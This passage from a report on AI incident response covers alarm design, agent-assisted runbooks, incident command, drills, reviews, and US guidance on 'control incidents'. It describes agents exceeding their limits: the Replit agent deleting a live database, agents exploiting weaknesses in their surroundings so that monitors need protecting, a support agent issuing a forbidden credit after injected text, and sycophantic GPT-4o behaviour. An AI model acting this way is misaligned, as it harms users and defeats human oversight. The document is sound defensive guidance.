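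Applying the ISA-18.2 definition would remove many current alerts. Lee's supply-chain study found that the strength of a distribution shift had almost no relation to the damage it did, so "distribution shift detected" gives an operator nothing to do. That message belongs in a log that people can search once they have another reason to suspect a fault.

Some alert floods have a single cause. If a component that all 50 slices depend on breaks, all 50 monitors may raise an alert in the same hour. The tool should send one alert that names the shared component and lists the slices underneath. Grouping could also combine two unrelated faults that start together, so the operator must be able to split the group.

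Another assumption is that a limit has a known physical meaning, such as the level at which a plant's designers calculate that a vessel will overflow. There is no equivalent calculation for how far a model's average confidence can fall before customers suffer. A team has to learn such limits from past incidents or choose them by judgement, and should expect to revise them.

Reducing the number of alarms also doesn't help detect faults that no monitor measures. Microsoft's generative-AI monitors raised more false alarms and missed more incidents than those on other services. A silent failure is more like the false valve reading at Milford Haven. HSE recommended that displays compare how much material enters and leaves the process, which reveals a blockage even when a valve reading is wrong. An AI service can compare message counts in the same way. If 1,000 messages arrive in an hour and the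 three queues receive 940, then 60 are missing, whatever the model's confidence scores are. But a message in the wrong queue doesn't change the total, so the company still has to check the content of some messages.

### Runbooks that an agent reads and corrects

In Microsoft's data, incidents with a troubleshooting guide ended sooner, although this could be because engineers write guides for easier problems. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an attempt to improve such guides at Amazon Web Services. It involved eight engineers who took turns on call for an online data reporting service, which was not an AI system.

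The team's rules already required every automatic alarm to link to a page that explained the alarm, how to verify it and how to resolve it. In the first phase, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 read each new ticket, searched the runbook and then the logs, and posted a first assessment. In the second phase, another agent compared that assessment with what had resolved the ticket, then suggested changes to the runbook. Engineers made all the decisions and reviewed every change.

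The two phases lasted 17 weeks and included 232 tickets. These totals and averages come from adding up the weekly figures:

| | Phase 1 (8 weeks) | Phase 2 (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Runbook updates | 28 | 21 |
| Updates per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
| Growth of the documentation, in words | 23% | 8% |

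The table doesn't support D'Antonio and Xie's conclusion that incidents ended faster. Resolution times fell during the first phase, from a peak of 12.9 days for alarm tickets in week 3 to 0.7 days in week 8, but rose again to 8.8 days in the seventh week of the second phase. The study had no period without the agent for comparison, and a ticket's age depends on much besides how quickly someone understands the problem. D'Antonio and Xie write that they would have preferred to measure time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system did not record it.

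Engineers made fewer runbook updates after the second agent was introduced, although it was meant to increase them. The paper gives a total of 28 updates for the whole study, but that is the figure for the first phase alone. The decline could mean that the runbook was nearly complete by then. It could also mean that busy engineers ignored the suggestions, since two of the weeks with the most tickets had very few updates, though some quiet weeks had few too. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards updates.

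The researchers' measure of how specific the documentation was fell slightly in both phases. It gives high scores to words that appear often in a few documents, and they hesitate to interpret it. They also report that engineers praised the system and wanted to keep it. The clearest measured benefit is speed. The agent posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds and cost about one cent per incident.

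The agent was weakest on new problems. When an internal software library caused an incident that no runbook covered, the agent retrieved a loosely related page that didn't help. An engineer solved the problem by intuition and wrote a new page. Another time, the agent suggested checking a log file that did not exist, and a reviewer rejected the change. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because doing so can lead it to settle on a bad solution.

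A runbook helps when the next incident resembles a past one and the same steps still work. Both are less likely with AI. Gibberish from a model can come from a damaged processor, a bad configuration or a compiler bug, so a runbook that lists one cause per symptom will often mislead. A new model version can also make tested steps obsolete. Containment steps should stay valid longer than diagnostic steps. "If more than 15% of refund messages are in the wrong queue, send refund messages to staff" works for any of these causes, provided enough staff are available.

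### Incident command

Incident command puts one person in charge of the response, like the coordinator Kumakaw described at Google. Californian fire services developed it after the 1970 wildfires, when many agencies fought the same fires without a common organisation. Online services later adopted it.

The evidence for appointing an incident commander is mainly the judgement of people who have used the practice. Comparing incidents with and without a commander would be misleading, because organisations appoint commanders for their worst incidents. The reasoning is still sound for AI. During Cloudflare's outage, several teams worked on different services at once and some suspected an attack, so someone had to keep track of what each team knew and had changed.

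A fire service knows when there is a fire, but a silent failure in an AI system can continue for weeks before anyone declares an incident. In August 2025, Anthropic received complaints early in the month and opened its investigation near the end. A team therefore needs a rule for opening an incident on weak evidence. For example, it could open one after three similar complaints from different customers in one day, and the person in charge could close it if a check finds nothing.

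Slow incidents also last longer than one shift, so each new commander needs a written record of what the team has ruled out and which actions are still in force. Otherwise the night shift may repeat a test or remove a restriction that the day shift added for a good reason.

### Drills

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and decide what they would do at each stage. A live drill introduces a fault into a real system or a copy of it. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, a column for privacy professionals, notes that many organisations have tested their plans for cyberattacks in this way, but few have updated those plans for AI incidents. CNAS (2025), a US security policy think tank, recommends regular exercises that include government, companies and non-profit groups.

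A drill prepares people only for the kind of event it imitates. Cyberattack exercises often begin with a clear sign, such as a ransom note, so they give little practice in noticing a silent failure. One scenario presented with IQT's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) is closer to a silent failure. A data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos that has been assessing a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The participants must decide what to do about an assessment that people may already have relied on.

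A live drill can also measure whether people find the fault. The message-sorting company could replay last month's traffic through a copy of the service and swap two labels for one type of customer. It would give the operator a single complaint and no alert, then record how long they take to identify the affected customer type, choose an action and check the result. Some drills should run with the response software switched off, because Bainbridge's argument implies that operators will otherwise lack practice when the software fails.

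Operators who know about a drill will look harder than usual, so the times measured will be shorter than in a real incident. Repeating the same fault mostly tests their memory. To vary the faults, a team can reuse its own past incidents if it has stored the data and has permission to use it.

### Blameless reviews

In a blameless review, reviewers examine what people knew at the time and why their actions seemed reasonable, without punishing honest mistakes. The argument is that people who fear punishment leave out details others need to prevent a repeat. Aviation has relied on this reasoning for decades. In the NIST workshop talk *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) points to aviation's de-identified reports and suggests a similar channel for AI engineers.

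A 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average, compared with groups that had none. This supports reviewing events together. It doesn't establish how much avoiding blame adds, and a software team's review may be less effective than the debriefs in those studies.

Review forms usually include a field for "the root cause", which assumes that there is only one and that someone can find it. Turri lists three reasons why this is difficult for AI. A failure can depend closely on where and how people use the system. It can also arise at many stages, including when data change and when a team retrains the model or responds to an earlier incident. And a model's behaviour often doesn't reveal what produced it. OpenAI's explanation of the flattery in GPT-4o illustrates the difficulty of naming a single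 root cause, because it involves several changes that had each looked beneficial.

A review can handle this by listing possible contributors and the evidence for each. Suppose the message-sorting model's error rate rises from 8% to 18% after a release, and falls only to 11% after a rollback:

| Possible contributor | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The new release | In a random half of the traffic returned to the old version, errors fell to 11%, while the other half stayed at 18% | Shown by a test |
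| A new refund form on the website | Most of the remaining extra errors are in messages sent through the form | Plausible, not tested |
| A change in grading | A new member of staff began grading that week | Not yet checked |

If the reviewers had to name one cause, they would choose the release and close the case with 3 of the 10 percentage points unexplained. With the table, they can decide what to test next. They can also agree on improvements that don't depend on the answer, such as a separate monitor for messages from the form.

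The review also needs a different standard for declaring a problem solved. When a failure happens in only some runs, the reviewers should record the failure rate before and after the repair, the number of runs, and a date for repeating the measurement.

Incident reviews should look for causes beyond "the model made a mistake," just as they should look beyond "human error." In the Replit case, the useful question was why the agent had permission to delete a live database. Reviewers can't interview an agent as they would an engineer, so they need its trace.

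### Official guidance

Official documents cover different parts of this work, and the differences matter most for silent failures:

| Document | Subject | Does it cover wrong answers without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-61r3 (April 2025) | Cybersecurity incidents in most kinds of organisation | Generally not |
| Ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026) | Agents that act outside their limits, mainly in training and evaluation | Only if an agent takes significant uninstructed actions |
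| NIST IR 8621 (November 2026) | Views and findings from the May 2026 workshop | Yes, but it reports on a discussion |

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the main US guidance on computer security incidents. It replaced a 2012 edition that described response as a cycle that a separate team ran from time to time and usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition makes response part of everyday risk management. It advises teams to share many lessons as soon as they find them, without waiting for recovery to end. This carries over well to AI, because Anthropic's overlapping faults lasted long enough for an early lesson to help with the later faults.

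Nelson and colleagues leave out detailed instructions, which they consider too varied and too quick to change for a fixed publication. They define an incident mainly as a threat to information "without lawful authority" or a breach of security rules, which usually excludes an authorised engineer releasing a worse model.

The ten practices address a newer problem, the control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines this as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits on its task or the means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the organisation running the agent nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

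For a customer support agent, the boundaries might work as follows:

- If the agent issues a large credit that its rules forbid, and nobody told it to, that is a control incident.
- If a software limit blocks the credit at the last moment, that is probably a near-miss.
- If hostile text in a customer's message told the agent to issue the credit, the agencies count the action as instructed, so the primary cause is the attack.
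- If the agent looks up the wrong order and refuses a valid refund, it has made an ordinary error within its task, although the company still has an incident to handle.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Preparation includes giving agents only the access they need, writing down intended responses to defined scenarios, building ways to stop an agent quickly and running drills. The agencies also tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. This differs from ordinary reliability work, where a server doesn't look for ways around its limits. A team that relies on a monitor therefore has to protect the monitor from the agent, and securing monitors is one of the ten practices.

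The guidance in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) is aimed especially at models that are not yet in use and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies add that it may also apply to companies that deploy agents. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. It also describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions outside the user's intent, which could include the hostile-text case above. A company that wants to count its incidents consistently should use the definition in the guidance.

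All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies ask organisations to set up severity scoring now but leave the scores themselves for future work, so two companies may rate the same event very differently.

The third document followed a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST says it covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, including silent failures. It does not yet give operators instructions, but its next steps include an update of SP 800-61, resources for model developers, and work on monitoring and evidence. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) has already proposed a framework for extending existing incident response to AI malfunctions, such as bad management decisions or losses from an agent's automatic transactions.

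### Help for affected third parties

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the October guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance does include coordination with affected parties among its ten practices, and it recommends that developers set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But it is written for the organisations that run the agents. A company that finds someone else's agent in its systems may not know whose agent it is, whom to call or whether the agent is still active.

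An affected company needs facts that only the developer may have, including which accounts the agent used, what it read or changed, and when it started and stopped. The developer may hesitate to share a trace that contains trade secrets or other customers' data. A tool can reduce this conflict by producing an extract limited to actions on the affected company's systems. The company then has to trust that the extract is complete, so it should compare the extract with its own logs.

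### What does not carry over easily

Industrial practices depend on fast, trustworthy measurements. A plant operator can read a pressure gauge within seconds, and a web server returns an error code with each failed request. But operators of many AI services find out late or never whether an output was correct.

A fixed set of test messages with known answers can fill part of this gap. If the sorting company sends 200 of them through the live service every hour, it will quickly notice a fault that affects everyone. But it could easily miss a fault like Anthropic's misrouting in its early weeks. At a rate of 0.8%, an average of 1.6 test messages per run would reach the wrong servers, and a fifth of the runs would contain no misrouted message. The test set also stays the same when customers start writing about something new, so the company has to grade some live messages as well.

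Privacy is a second obstacle. A plant operator may inspect any gauge, but, as Anthropic found, an engineer is often not allowed to read the conversation that went wrong. Software can examine conversations inside a restricted system and return only counts. This can locate a fault without revealing what anyone wrote, but only if someone has already thought to count that kind of fault. Very small groups need protection too, because a count of one can identify a person. However, a tool that hides every group with fewer than 20 customers will also hide a complete failure in a group of 12.

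Many companies use a model run by an outside supplier. They can't see which server handled a request, may not know that the supplier has changed something, and may be unable to roll back the change. Incident command doesn't solve this, since a commander has no authority over the supplier's engineers.

Information from suppliers doesn't automatically reach these customers either. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as an exchange among frontier developers, researchers, governments and civil society, without mentioning the businesses that build on the models. A customer can ask for its contract to include notice of changes and an emergency contact, record the model version with every request, and keep a second supplier ready. That supplier's model will need its own prompts and tests, because instructions that suit one model may work badly with another.

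### Requirements for an incident tool

A team building or buying an incident tool can turn these practices into requirements and test each one before relying on it. The numbers are starting points that the team should adjust to its own service.

| Practice | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm review | The tool rejects any alert that could wake someone unless it has an owner, an expected action and a time limit | Try to create one without an action |
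| Control of alarm floods | Alerts that share a component and a start time arrive as one message that the operator can split | Break a shared component in a copy of the service and count the messages |
| Balance checks | Every processing stage reports how many requests entered and left | Drop 5% of the requests at one stage and see whether the display locates the loss |
| Runbooks | Each alert links to containment steps that show the model version on which someone last tried them | Change the model and check that the tool marks the steps as untested |
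| Review of runbook changes | An agent can suggest changes but can't use them until a person approves them | Plant a wrong suggestion and ask the agent about the same fault again |
| Incident command | One screen shows who is in charge, which actions are in force and what the team has ruled out | Have someone new take over using only that screen |
| Drills | The tool can replay a past silent failure with automatic response switched off | Measure how long an operator takes to find the slice from one complaint |
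| Evidence collection | One command saves traces, settings and versions before a rollback | Roll back, then try to reproduce the failure from the saved files |
| Blameless review | The form accepts several contributors, each with its evidence, and allows "not established" | Enter an incident that nobody has explained |
| Least privilege | Operators see counts by default, and access to customers' text expires after an hour | Check whether access ends without anyone acting |
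| Coordination with affected parties | The tool can extract an agent's actions on one outside company's systems | Compare an extract with that company's own logs in a joint drill |
| Supplier management | Every request record includes the supplier's model version, and fixed test messages run hourly | Switch the version without telling the operator |
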